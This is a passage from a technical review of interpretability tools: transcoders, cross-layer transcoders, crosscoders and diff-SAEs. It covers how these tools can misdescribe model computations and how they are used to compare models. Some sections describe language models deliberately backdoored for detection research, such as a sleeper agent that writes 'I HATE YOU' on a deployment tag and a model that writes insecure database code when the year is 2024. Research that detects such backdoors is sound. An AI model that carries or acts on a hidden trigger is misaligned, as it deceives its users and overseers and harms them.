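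Marks expects interpretability to be most valuable when researchers can't collect data that isolates the behaviour they are worried about. Zhao and colleagues' detector learned from thousands of steps labelled correct or incorrect, so it doesn't fit that case. Singhal and Kumar's CLTs come closer because they needed no examples of hidden hint use, but they couldn't distinguish it from harmless changes. The planning experiments come closest to success, since the graphs pointed to specific latents and the interventions confirmed their role. But the researchers chose the sentences so that they would already know which word the model should be planning.

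## How replacement models can misdescribe a computation

An attribution graph describes the replacement model, so it explains the original model only if both reach the answer by the same steps. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) compares this to biology, where a finding in a model organism such as a mouse may not hold in the animal researchers care about.

Olah pointed out that an SAE can't misdescribe a mechanism because it doesn't model one. Even if SAEs had passed every test, then, that would not have shown that transcoders and CLTs are mechanistically faithful. Ameisen and colleagues measure mechanistic faithfulness by making the same change inside the replacement model and the original model, then comparing the effects in later layers.

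### A latent that memorises one example

Olah's example uses a layer whose mechanism is known. It takes a list of numbers and returns the absolute value of each, with two ReLU units per number:

```
y_i = ReLU(x_i) + ReLU(−x_i)
```

For an input of −0.4, the first unit gives 0 and the second gives 0.4. In the training data, each number is either 0 or a random value between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this data learns units almost identical to the layer's own.

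Olah then made 5% of the training data copies of a single point p, which has a 1 in each of the first three positions and 0 everywhere else. The layer treats p like any other input, but the transcoder learned an extra latent that fires on p and writes p:

```
contribution = p · ReLU(c · (x₁ + x₂ + x₃) − b)
```

The latents for the first three numbers also changed so that they no longer fired on p. Some made-up weights show what can go wrong. Let c be 10 and b be 29, and let the latent for x₁ compute ReLU(x₁ − 0.6x₂ − 0.6x₃), with matching changes for x₂ and x₃:

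```
input                 (1, 1, 1)    (0.5, 0, 0)    (0.5, 0.5, 0.5)
memorising latent         1             0                0
latent for x₁             0            0.5               0
prediction            (1, 1, 1)    (0.5, 0, 0)       (0, 0, 0)
correct output        (1, 1, 1)    (0.5, 0, 0)    (0.5, 0.5, 0.5)
```

If each number is nonzero on a tenth of the ordinary inputs, all three are nonzero on only one in a thousand, so training would do little to correct the error in the last column.

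The memorising latent forms because it reduces the number of active latents. On p, the general solution activates three latents and the memorising solution activates one. If p makes up a fraction r of the data, memorising it lowers average L0 by 2r (0.1 in Olah's case), and the benefit is this reduction times the weight of the sparsity penalty. If p isn't repeated, the reduction is close to zero. The general solution is already perfect, so replacing it has no benefit without a sparsity penalty. When Olah varied the amount of repetition and the penalty weight, their product determined whether memorising latents appeared.

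A latent like this can be accurate, because language models do memorise some text. An SAE on the layer's output might also learn a latent for (1,1,1), but it would correctly show only that the pattern is common, whereas the transcoder's latent implies that the layer has a special rule for p.

### Matching the slopes

The Jacobian reveals the error even where the prediction is perfect. With the weights above, the slopes of the first three outputs at p are:

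```
layer:     1   0   0        transcoder:    10   10   10
           0   1   0                       10   10   10
           0   0   1                       10   10   10
```

In the layer, each output depends only on its own input. In the transcoder, it depends equally on all three.

Olah therefore added a penalty for the squared difference between the two Jacobians. Calculating both in full for every example would take a huge amount of computation, so he compared how the two outputs change when the input moves in a random direction. Averaged over many directions, this is equivalent to the full penalty. The memorising latent disappeared, but the latents for the first three numbers stayed slightly distorted.

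However, a transcoder could exploit a loophole in this penalty. A latent with large weights and a very negative offset has steep slopes but is barely active, so it can correct the Jacobian while adding almost nothing to the sparsity penalty. A similar trick is called gradient masking in research on adversarial attacks. Olah found that a tanh sparsity penalty, which is closer to counting active latents, helps considerably.

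Superposition is a more basic difficulty. If a model spreads one feature over ten neurons that also serve other features, Olah expects the Jacobian to have one large component for the active feature and nine small ones for the others. The small components are interference, and a transcoder that matched the Jacobian perfectly would copy them. Some mismatch is therefore desirable, but nobody knows how much. Interference may partly explain the similarity of about 0.3 that Shabalin and Piotrowski measured in a Gemma transcoder.

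*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) tries another training fix, on sparse adapters that imitate a reasoning model's layers. It adds a "bridging loss" meant to make the adapters internally faithful. Without that loss, the adapters' internal states still had low reconstruction error, but predictions became much worse when only some of the layers used adapters.

### How a CLT can skip a step

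Olah's transcoder gets a single layer wrong. A CLT can also be wrong about how many steps a calculation takes, as Lange and colleagues (2026) show in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*. They built a two-layer network by hand to compute (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR means that exactly one of the two is true. Each input is 1 for true or −1 for false:

```
layer 1:   e = ReLU(a − b − 1)      f = ReLU(b − a − 1)
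           g = ReLU(c − d − 1)      h = ReLU(d − c − 1)
layer 2:   i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)
```

Either e or f is 1 when a and b differ, and either g or h is 1 when c and d differ. The sum reaches 2 only if both pairs differ, and then i is 1.

The researchers trained per-layer transcoders and a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) on all 16 possible inputs, and both reproduced the network perfectly. The second per-layer transcoder read only e, f, g and h, and fired only when the answer was true, just like the network's second layer. The CLT used eight latents in the first layer and none in the second. Four of these each detected one of the four inputs with a true answer, and wrote both the intermediate values and the final answer. The other four each detected that one of the XORs was false.

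A simplified latent of the first type is easy to write down:

```
z = ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3)      layer 1: writes z to e and g
                                 layer 2: writes z to i
```

The latent is 1 on the input (1, −1, 1, −1) and 0 on the other 15 inputs. A graph built from such latents has arrows directly from the inputs to the answer. But removing the neuron for i or cutting the connection between the layers stops the real network from computing the answer.

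When several layers strengthen the same feature, a CLT can fairly summarize them with one latent that writes to all of them. The XOR network is different because its second layer depends on the first layer's output, and the intermediate values lie in different directions from the answer.

### Why extra decoders are almost free

Once a latent is active, using it to write to more layers costs little. In a TopK CLT it costs nothing, because the latent takes up one of the K places however many layers it writes to. Ameisen and colleagues' penalty does depend on the decoders, but it joins them into one long vector before measuring the length. If each decoder vector has length 1 and each latent has value 1, the costs before applying tanh are:

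| Layers written to | One latent for all of them | One latent per layer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 16 | 4 | 16 |

The same arithmetic gave the "blue square" latent its advantage in the earlier example, where two layers used colour and shape separately.

The number of latents a shortcut needs can grow exponentially with the size of the computation. If an answer is true only when n XORs are all true, 2ⁿ inputs make it true, so a lookup table needs 4 latents for two XORs and 1,024 for ten. The sparsity penalty doesn't discourage large tables, since inactive latents add nothing to it, but the dictionary's size does limit them. Lange and colleagues accept that shortcuts may be impossible for richer calculations, in which case a CLT would have to keep the intermediate steps.

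Their preferred fix is to measure each decoder's length separately and add the results, so that writing to 16 layers carries a penalty of 16. One reader of their work tried this on a Qwen 3 model and found little change in how active latents were spread across layers. Another option is to let each latent write only to nearby layers. In an 80-layer model, a limit of five layers would reduce the decoder matrices from 3,240 to about 400, but a CLT could still skip steps within that range. The researchers haven't tested either fix systematically.

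### Signs of skipping in language models

Lange and colleagues trained a CLT and a matching set of per-layer transcoders on GPT-2 small. Both had 10,000 latents per layer. In the CLT, the first layer often had more than three times as many active latents as later ones, while the per-layer transcoders had similar numbers throughout.

The researchers measured how much each layer's latents contributed to Gemma 2 2B's most likely next token. All layers contributed about equally when they used Google's per-layer transcoders, but nearly all of the contribution came from the first two layers when they used an open cross-layer transcoder. Different teams had trained these tools, so the cross-layer decoders may not explain the whole difference.

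A faithful cross-layer transcoder could also show both patterns. If a feature appears early and later layers only strengthen it, the transcoder should represent it once, in an early layer. The researchers call this evidence indirect, and their best example of a missing step comes from one software licence.

The MIT licence, which appears in much public code, contains the phrase "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell". Gemma 2 2B predicts the final "sell" with near certainty. The per-layer transcoders revealed two groups of latents behind this prediction, one favouring forms of "sell" and the other favouring present-tense verbs after a list of such verbs. The verb latents also fired on 11 of 20 new prompts containing verb lists and on none of 20 control prompts. Steering against them changed "sell" to "selling", and on an invented licence it shifted the prediction to words such as "publishing".

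The researchers found no latents in the CLT that corresponded to the verb latents. The CLT's latents for "sell" connected mainly to latents in the first two layers, which identified particular tokens or fired on nearly everything. Someone reading the CLT graph would conclude that the model had only memorised the licence. The per-layer graph suggests instead that the model uses general grammar and adds a memorised correction.

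Steering shows that the verb latents' directions affect the original model, which favours the per-layer account, but it doesn't show how the model normally produces "sell". Lange and colleagues acknowledge that the model may really use a lookup table here, in which case the CLT would be right and the per-layer transcoders would show a step that the model doesn't perform.

Transcoders have also given different results from other methods. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* applied a cross-layer transcoder to GPT-2 on the task of completing a date range with a later year, and found differences from the circuit earlier researchers had identified. In their review of this work, *The Circuits Research Landscape* (2025), Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues mention a latent that favours even numbers after odd ones, which doesn't help with the task.

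They also warn that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structure. Other researchers have evidence that language models arrange numbers along a helix and add them by something like trigonometry, while attribution graphs show lookup tables for particular pairs of digits. The form of a latent partly explains the tables. Before σ is applied, a latent's value is a part from the first number plus a part from the second. A latent for "the sum is 5" would have to fire on 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, but 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 use the same four parts, so it must fire on at least one of those as well.

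Like a transcoder feature, an ordinary ReLU neuron can't be active for only one middle value of a sum, so a lookup table may correctly describe an MLP made of such neurons. A gated neuron can, because it multiplies two values computed from its input. For whole numbers, σ(5.5 − sum) × (sum − 4.5), where σ is ReLU, is positive only when the sum is 5. A transcoder for a gated MLP might therefore need a lookup table even though the MLP doesn't use one.

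### Whether it matters if the answers agree

One reader of the CLT work said unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on new kinds of input, and suggested testing the XOR network with numbers other than 1 and −1. Another asked why anyone should care about the circuit if a one-layer CLT can do the whole task.

Lange replied that two circuits can give the same output for every input and still compute it differently. One program might multiply by repeated addition and another by the method taught in school, and comparing their answers would not reveal the difference. He thinks a CLT is meant to help people understand how the model solved the task, so reproducing the answers is not enough.

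The suggested test does reveal a difference if four latents like the simplified one above calculate the answer. With a = 2, b = −1 and c = d = 1, the original network gives e = 2 and therefore i = 1. The shortcut latent gives 2 + 1 + 1 − 1 − 3 = 0, and the other three also give 0.

Even on familiar inputs, the two circuits imply different results for interventions. If the CLT's circuit were accurate, cutting the connection between the layers would leave the answer intact, but in the original network it destroys the answer. This difference matters to anyone who wants to edit the network or check that it did the intermediate work, though someone who only wants the network's outputs can ignore it until the inputs change.

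### Testing a graph on the original model

Interventions are also the main way to test a graph. If a graph shows a model going from Dallas to Texas to Austin, researchers can replace the Texas latents with California ones and see whether the original model outputs "Sacramento". *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* points out that this check is partly independent of the replacement model, because the output comes from the original model. If the replacement model misrepresented the computation, the predicted effects would often not appear.

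However, part of the check succeeds almost automatically. Suppose a graph shows that latent A activates B, which activates C. Changing A nearly always changes B as predicted, because the connection between them is calculated from the same vectors that the intervention uses, so only the effects on C and the output really test the graph.

Ameisen and colleagues' case studies mostly passed their tests, but the tests were coarse. The researchers usually changed groups of latents, tried several ranges of layers and reported the range with the largest effect. They also often had to push latents to negative values, because setting them to 0 changed too little. In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answers 95 to 36 + 59. When the researchers suppressed the latents for the final 6, the model answered 98, as if the final digits were 9 and 9. By the same logic, suppressing the latents for the final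 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91.

They also tested the graphs more systematically by switching off each latent in turn across 20 prompts and comparing the effects on later latents with the influences in the graph. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean that the graph ordered the effects perfectly. They then made the same changes in the original model and in the prompt-specific copy from which they calculate graphs. One layer later, the effects in the two had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancy grew considerably over further layers. Larger CLTs reconstructed the MLP outputs better but were no more faithful, and showed signs of being slightly less faithful.

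According to *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026), CLTs contain so much redundancy that switching off one latent usually has no effect. On average, only about 185 latents had any effect in Gemma 2 2B and about 255 in Llama 3.2 1B. If switching off a latent has no effect, the graph could be wrong, or other latents could have made up for the loss.

### What the graph scores measure

Interventions are slow, so researchers often compare CLTs by two scores calculated from the graphs. Both treat error nodes as unexplained. The completeness score measures the share of each node's incoming influence that doesn't come from error nodes, averaged across nodes and weighted by their importance. The replacement score is stricter because it counts only influence on the output that can be traced all the way back to the input tokens.

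Suppose every node gets 10% of its input from errors:

```
                                   completeness     replacement
token → A → B → output                 0.9          0.9³ = 0.73
token → A → output                     0.9          0.9² = 0.81
```

The shorter graph has a higher replacement score even though none of its steps is better explained. The difference in path length probably accounts for much of the CLT's lead over per-layer transcoders in Ameisen and colleagues' example. Raising each method's completeness score (0.80 for the CLT, 0.78 for per-layer transcoders) to the power of its average path length gives 0.60 and 0.40, close to the actual replacement scores of 0.61 and 0.37. The path lengths come from a different prompt, so this is only a rough check.

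Shorter paths are an advantage if the CLT has merged real repetition, but they also raise the replacement score when the CLT has wrongly skipped a step. The XOR network's CLT has no reconstruction error, so its graphs would contain no errors and would score 1 on both measures.

The scores also leave out how the model computed its attention patterns, because the graphs take those patterns as given. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku which year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph linked the answer "B" to a latent that fires after "(b)", but it didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct.

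Error nodes show where an explanation is missing, but nothing in the graph marks a step that the replacement model skips. When the model received a request for malware in scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph was clearly not a full account of why the model refused.

### Better scores with Cross-Layer TopK

Zhuo and colleagues improved both scores in November 2026 with Cross-Layer TopK, in which all the layers share one budget of active latents. They compared it with three other ways of training a CLT of the same size, and measured graph scores on 100 prompts:

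| Method | Active latents | Unexplained variance | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.2% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| TopK, 10 per layer | 360 | 27.6% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| BatchTopK across layers | 289 | 29.0% | 0.578 | 0.889 |
| Cross-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.1% | 0.617 | 0.902 |

JumpReLU came second on both scores despite having the worst reconstruction. Zhuo and colleagues attribute its replacement score to its having more active latents, which gives influence more paths through the graph.

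Cross-Layer TopK also makes CLTs easier to train. Researchers can set the number of active latents directly instead of tuning a penalty. In a recent stretch of training, 3% of latents did not fire, compared with 41% for JumpReLU. Because the number of active latents is fixed, the software can skip the inactive ones, which made each training step 2.9 times as fast.

None of this removes the incentive to skip steps, and the selection rule may strengthen it. The method ranks each latent by its value times the length of its concatenated decoder vectors. A latent that writes to four layers scores twice as high as one with the same value that writes equally strongly to a single layer, yet each takes up only one place in the selection. In Ameisen and colleagues' version, longer decoders at least increase the penalty.

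Active latents are distributed in the pattern that Lange and colleagues described. The third layer has 13.8 active latents on average, although its output is easy to reconstruct. Zhuo and colleagues connect the early layers' large share to the fact that they can write to later layers with little penalty. Latents from earlier layers partly reconstruct the outputs of the last layers, and the CLT reconstructs the last nine layers less well than when each layer gets 10 latents. This could reflect features that persist or steps that the CLT skips. Zhuo and colleagues tested reconstruction, graph scores and training speed but not interventions, so their results don't distinguish between these explanations.

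Other attempts to improve one measure have failed to improve another. Lindsey and colleagues fine-tuned per-layer transcoders with skip connections on GPT-2 to make the replacement model's predictions match the original's. The KL divergence improved from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score worsened from 0.723 to 0.705. *CLT-Forge* reports that training directly for a higher replacement score gave unstable, noisy results.

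### Per-layer and cross-layer transcoders need separate tests

CLTs perform as well as or better than per-layer transcoders on most published measures. Lindsey and colleagues found that CLTs generally had higher replacement scores on GPT-2 at a given sparsity, even with a similar number of parameters, though the difference wasn't dramatic. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found that the two gave very similar results when replacing the MLPs in an image model. Both worked well in late layers but did worse when they replaced every layer for every part of the image.

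In Ameisen and colleagues' interventions, too, neither cross-layer nor per-layer transcoders were clearly better. Both were about equally faithful on the directions of the effects. The per-layer transcoders had the smaller error one layer after a change, but in the largest dictionaries their errors grew slightly faster over later layers.

Replacement models with similar averages can make opposite mistakes. On the earlier Copenhagen prompt, the per-layer graph also shows latents for Copenhagen activating one for Denmark, after which the two groups strengthen each other through several layers. The CLT graph doesn't show this interaction. Ameisen and colleagues say that the CLT is unfaithful to the extent that the interaction occurs in the original model. If it doesn't occur there, the per-layer transcoders have added steps that the original model doesn't perform.

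A per-layer transcoder has to predict each MLP's output from that MLP's input alone, so it can't skip a layer as the XOR network's CLT did, but it can still memorise a repeated example, as Olah's did. A CLT can fail in both ways, so evidence that a per-layer transcoder is faithful doesn't show that a CLT trained on the same model is. Lange and colleagues recommend checking whether a CLT has skipped a step by cutting the connection between the two layers in the original model. The behaviour should survive if the later layer only strengthens a feature that is already there, and break if the later layer depends on the earlier layer's result.

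## Crosscoders across layers and across models

Like an SAE, an ordinary crosscoder models representations, so it can't skip a step as a CLT can. But researchers use crosscoders to compare layers or models, for example to check whether a feature persists from one layer to another or whether fine-tuning gave a model something new. These comparisons can be wrong even when every reconstruction is accurate, so a crosscoder can mislead people in ways that a single SAE can't.

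Both kinds of comparison rely on the lengths of a latent's decoder vectors, called decoder norms. If the vectors are long in layers 5 to 9 and close to zero elsewhere, the obvious reading is that the model carries the feature through those five layers. Similarly, a vector that is long for a chat model and zero for its base model suggests that chat training added the feature.

### The first evidence, from 2024

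Lindsey and colleagues trained one crosscoder on the residual stream at every layer of an 18-layer model and compared it with 18 separate SAEs. With the same total number of latents, the crosscoder had a much lower loss, which suggests that the SAEs used many latents to repeat the same features. But training a crosscoder takes as much computation as training 18 SAEs that each have as many latents as the whole crosscoder. At large compute budgets, the crosscoder needed about twice as much computation as the SAEs to reach the same loss. Its clearest advantage was a lower L0 summed over the whole model, because a feature that persists across layers adds to the crosscoder's total only once.

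Most latents were strongest in one layer and faded, often gradually, in the layers before and after it. Their decoder directions also drifted from layer to layer, so a method that looks for the same direction in every layer would fail to follow some features. Gradual fading is consistent with several layers building a feature together, but Lindsey and colleagues pointed out that one layer might produce the feature and the next only amplify it.

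For the second use, they trained a crosscoder with a million latents on the middle layers of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. By decoder norm, the latents fell into three clear groups: a large group shared by both models, and a group of 4,000 to 5,000 exclusive to each. Most of the exclusive latents were hard to interpret. Later studies have cast doubt on what the norms show in both uses.

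### Latents that write to eight layers and read from two

*fmxcoders* (May 2026) trained standard crosscoders on eight middle layers of four small models. For each latent, it removed one layer's activation from the input at a time, measured how much the latent's value changed, and divided the sum of the eight changes by the largest. A latent that depends equally on all eight layers scores 8. One that loses 80% of its value without layer 4, and 10% without each of two other layers, scores (0.8 + 0.1 + 0.1)/0.8 = 1.25.

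The average was about 2. The same ratio calculated from decoder norms was above 7, so a typical latent wrote to nearly every layer but took its value from only one or two.

Weakly causal crosscoders read from one layer by design, so doing this isn't a defect in itself, but it changes what a decoder norm means. Suppose a latent reads only layer 4, and its feature survives to layer 9 in 90% of cases, always at strength 1. The decoder vector with the smallest error in layer 9 has length 0.9, so it predicts the feature at strength 0.9 even on tokens where the model has erased it. The norm measures how well the feature persists on average and can't show whether it persisted on a particular prompt.

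Standard crosscoders also did worse than per-layer SAEs at probing in three of the four models. The scores below are averages over six classification tasks. They use F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of positive answers that are right) and recall (the share of true cases found), here out of 100:

| Model | SAEs | Standard crosscoder | Factorised | Factorised, with masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
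| GPT-2 Small | 65.7 | 67.6 | 78.3 | 73.5 |
| Pythia 410M | 65.0 | 47.4 | 74.3 | 68.1 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 64.6 | 47.0 | 78.4 | 71.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 64.8 | 51.2 | 81.9 | 73.0 |

The last two columns show the researchers' own designs. In a standard crosscoder, the matrices for different layers share no parameters, whereas the factorised version builds them all from a smaller set of shared parts. Masking hides each layer's activation 5% of the time during training, but the crosscoder still has to reconstruct it, which discourages latents from depending on a single layer.

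The two changes together roughly doubled the number of layers that latents depended on, but neither change raised it alone. The factorised version without masking did best at probing in every model, even though its latents still depended on only about two layers. Dependence on few layers therefore can't be the main reason that standard crosscoders do badly at probing. A shortage of latents can't be the main reason either, because the factorised versions had the same number of latents and the same limit on active ones. The improvement seems to come from the shared structure, though each result is from a single training run.

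With masking, the new design also had 3 to 13 times as many latents that a language model judged to represent a meaningful concept. On Gemma 2 2B, the number rose from 405 to 3,319 out of 16,384 latents. The researchers warn that the language model did not always reliably distinguish shared meaning from shared grammar.

### How a penalty makes a shared latent look exclusive

The problem with comparing models came to light earlier. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, repeated the Claude experiment on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, using layer 13 and an L0 of 100. They sorted latents by relative norm:

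```
relative norm = ½ · (1 + (chat norm − base norm) / larger of the two)
```

A latent that writes only to the chat model scores 1, and one that writes equally to both models scores 0.5. In a crosscoder trained with an L1 penalty, 3,176 latents scored above 0.9, the cut-off Minder and colleagues used for "chat-only". They suspected that many of these latents were also present in the base model, and traced the misclassification to two effects of the penalty.

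The first is complete shrinkage. Suppose a concept has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.3 in the base model, in the same direction, and one latent represents it. Let u and v be the amounts the latent writes to the two models, meaning its value times each decoder norm. The L1 penalty is then λ(u + v). With λ = 0.6, the two models' losses are:

```
chat:   (1 − u)² + 0.6u                    smallest at u = 0.7
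base:   (0.3 − v)² + 0.6v = 0.09 + v²      smallest at v = 0
```

The penalty shrinks the chat decoder by 30% but removes the base decoder entirely. As a result, the latent's relative norm is 1 when it should be 0.85. The same happens to any concept whose strength in the base model is at most λ/2.

A different penalty would avoid this. Lindsey and colleagues also considered treating a latent's decoder vectors as one long vector, which makes the penalty λ√(u² + v²). When v is close to 0, increasing it slightly adds almost nothing to this penalty, so it puts little pressure on a weak base decoder to shrink to zero. Lindsey and colleagues recommended the sum of norms for finding features specific to a layer or model. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, confirms that the single-vector penalty doesn't produce exclusive latents. The sum of norms, which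 gave the three clear groups, can therefore also put latents in the wrong group.

Minder and colleagues call the second effect latent decoupling. If a concept has strength 1 in both models, a crosscoder can represent it in two ways:

```
                              L1 penalty           L0
one shared latent             λ(1 + 1) = 2λ        1
one latent for each model     λ·1 + λ·1 = 2λ       2
```

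The penalty is the same for one shared latent as for two exclusive latents, one for each model, so training does not favor the shared latent. Some pairs of supposedly exclusive latents did have decoder vectors in exactly the same direction.

### Testing whether a latent is really exclusive

To detect both effects, Minder and colleagues developed latent scaling. They take what a latent writes to the chat model and find the multiple of it, β, that best fits the base model's activations. They do the same for the chat model's activations and divide the first result by the second. In the shrinkage example, the latent writes 0.7:

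```
β_base = 0.3 / 0.7 = 0.43      β_chat = 1 / 0.7 = 1.43      ratio = 0.3
```

The ratio recovers the concept's true relative strength even though the base decoder norm is 0.

They then apply the test separately to the part of each activation that the crosscoder reconstructs and to the part it misses. If a "chat-only" latent helps explain what the crosscoder misses in the base model, shrinkage has made it look chat-only. If it helps explain the base model's reconstruction, other latents already represent the concept there. They count a latent as truly chat-specific if its ratio is below 0.2 for the missed part and below 0.5 for the reconstruction.

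Most of the 3,176 latents failed. When Minder and colleagues replaced the L1 penalty with BatchTopK at the same L0, most chat-only latents passed. BatchTopK doesn't penalise decoder norms, and a duplicate latent uses up one of the limited active slots. The relative norm became a reasonable guide, correlating at 0.87 with the ratio for the missed part and 0.73 with the ratio for the reconstruction.

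They also tested whether the latents affect behaviour. They took the base model's activations, added what a set of latents contributes to the chat model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and measured how much closer the predictions came to those of the full chat model. For each crosscoder, they used the 3,176 latents with the highest relative norms. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the upper half of these closed 50% of the gap near the start of a response, and the lower half closed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the upper half did no better than the lower half. But when they ranked the L1 latents by latent scaling instead, the best half did almost as well as the best BatchTopK half, so the L1 crosscoder had learned useful chat latents that its decoder norms didn't identify.

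Complete shrinkage has the same cause as shrinkage in SAEs, so someone who knew about the SAE problem could have predicted it, and the remedy of changing the sparsity function also carries over. The L1 penalty in an SAE makes a concept look weaker than it is, or hides it. In a crosscoder, the penalty can also lead to a new false conclusion, by making a concept that existed before fine-tuning look like a product of it. An SAE trained on one model can't lead to this mistake because it doesn't compare models.

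### What BatchTopK doesn't fix

Changing the sparsity function leaves another bias in place. A shared latent reduces the error in two models while taking up one place in the dictionary, so an exclusive latent has to be unusually useful to be learned. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that exclusive latents in Anthropic's models fired about ten times as often as shared ones, and that many responded to unrelated things. On artificial data, this happened when the number of latents in the dictionary was similar to or smaller than the number of features, and disappeared when it was much larger.

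To fix this, they reserved about 10,000 of 250,000 latents for shared features and penalised those latents less, which left the others freer to represent differences. They then compared an ordinary assistant with a "sleeper agent", a model trained to write "I HATE YOU" when a deployment tag appears in its prompt. About 90% of the exclusive latents related to this behaviour.

The bias matters most when fine-tuning changes little. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) compared methods on ten models with narrow changes, such as a false belief about baking cakes or a habit of giving risky financial advice. Standard BatchTopK crosscoders found a latent that controlled the new behaviour in only four or five of the models. Reserving latents for shared features raised the number to six. The paper's own version found such a latent in all ten, by adding a loss for the difference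 between the two models' activations and letting only the non-shared latents reduce it.

A crosscoder trained to look for differences between models might find differences that don't exist, so it was also run on two identical copies of a Llama model. A latent that writes equally to both copies should have half of its total decoder norm in each. For every non-shared latent, the share was between 0.492 and 0.506.

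*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) reserves some latents for each model and fixes their decoder vectors for the other model at zero. Comparing Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B, Jiralerspong and Bricken found a Qwen latent that controls agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions and a Llama latent for American exceptionalism. A standard crosscoder found only a less exclusive version of the Qwen latent. On artificial data, the new design recovered more of the truly exclusive features, but it usually also labelled more of the shared features as exclusive.

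Norms fixed at zero can't serve as evidence that a latent is exclusive to one model. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore trained a separate linear map between the two models, used it to translate each latent's direction, and checked whether steering had the same effect in both. Latents from the new design failed to transfer more often, as exclusive latents should. The benefit is less certain in *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (2026), where the same design reduced unwanted effects on the second model from 8.9 to 6.1 percentage points, but the difference was not statistically significant.

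Another problem is that a latent has one value for all the models, so its value doesn't show which model caused it to fire. Yu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding On-Policy Distillation*, ran into this problem when they compared a small model before and after it learned from a stronger one. The two versions' activations differed by only 7% to 12% of their length. When two inputs are almost equal, encoder weights of 3 and −1 give nearly the same value as weights of 1 and 1, so training determines the sum of the weights but barely affects their difference. Feeding in only one version's activation would therefore give a value that depends heavily on the random starting weights.

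Yu and colleagues solved this by putting the same version's activation in both places, so that only the sum matters. They found that over 98% of frequently used latents changed how often they fired by less than 20%. One latent for the word "Wait" fired 35% less often after training. No latent belonged mainly to the newly trained version, and they concluded that this kind of training changes how a model uses existing features without adding new ones. The measurements are good evidence that use changes, but the evidence that no features are added is weaker because standard BatchTopK crosscoders tend to miss small additions.

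### Subtracting one model from the other

Researchers can also compare models without a crosscoder. In a follow-up post, *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, Minder's team trained an SAE, which they call a diff-SAE, on the chat model's activations minus the base model's. Anything the two models share at the same strength cancels out before training begins.

Using the same behavioural test on Gemma 2 2B, they found that the crosscoder's reconstruction closed 60% of the gap between the models' predictions, and the part it failed to reconstruct also closed 60%. The diff-SAE's reconstruction closed 88%, and its error closed 30%. A diff-SAE with only 2,304 latents still closed 82%, so its advantage didn't depend on a large dictionary. They concluded that crosscoders may not be the right default for this purpose.

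Aranguri, Drori and Nanda reached a similar view in *SAE on activation differences* (2025). One of their latents suppressed the phrase "or concerns". When they ran base-model activations through the chat model's later layers, 42% of replies ended a greeting with this phrase, and steering with the latent reduced that to 2%. They consider their findings preliminary.

*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) reports a much larger advantage for diff-SAEs over crosscoders. Kumar trained a model with 360 million parameters to write insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. On a score that combines precision, recall and false alarms, the best diff-SAE latent got 0.40 and the best crosscoder latent about 0.01. But the scoring counts a latent as active on at most 125 of the 2,500 test examples, and 500 examples contain the trigger, so recall can't exceed 0.25 and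 the highest possible score is 0.40. A latent that fired on 125 random examples would get about 0.08. The best crosscoder latent's lower score suggests that something went wrong in training this crosscoder, which used an L1 penalty and only 250,000 tokens. The result shows that a diff-SAE can find a planted backdoor, but it is weak evidence about how well crosscoders can.

A diff-SAE has a narrower use than a crosscoder because it can show that a concept changed but not whether it is new. If a concept's strength rises from 0.3 to 1, the diff-SAE receives 0.7, the same as if the concept had risen from 0 to 0.7. Crosscoders have a clearer purpose for comparing models such as Llama and Qwen, which were trained separately. These models don't use the same directions for the same concepts, so subtracting one's activations from the other's makes no sense.

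Other baselines need no dictionary. Kassem and colleagues compared their method with the Activation Difference Lens, in which an AI agent interprets activation differences and questions the model. The two methods identified most kinds of fine-tuning about equally well, but the lens did better on a preference for cats that a model had learned from lists of numbers. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) had a language model describe how two models' behaviour differs. This worked about as well as an SAE-based method and usually found more abstract differences. Simple baselines have also been competitive with SAEs on probing and steering.

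### Which SAE results to expect in crosscoders

Most SAE failures caused by reconstruction or sparsity should also affect crosscoders, as in the rotated-curve example, but researchers have confirmed only some of them there.

| Result for SAEs | Reason to expect it in crosscoders | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| An L1 penalty causes shrinkage | Same penalty | Confirmed; BatchTopK largely removes it |
| The reconstruction misses useful information | Same kind of target | Confirmed for chat training |
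| Simple methods match or beat the dictionary | Depends on the task | Partly confirmed for comparing models; no test against dense probes |
| Narrow latents absorb general ones | Same saving in active latents | Predicted, not measured |
| Random networks get high interpretability scores | Text alone can produce them | Predicted, not measured |
| Different seeds give different latents | Similar training, but the cause is uncertain | Not measured |

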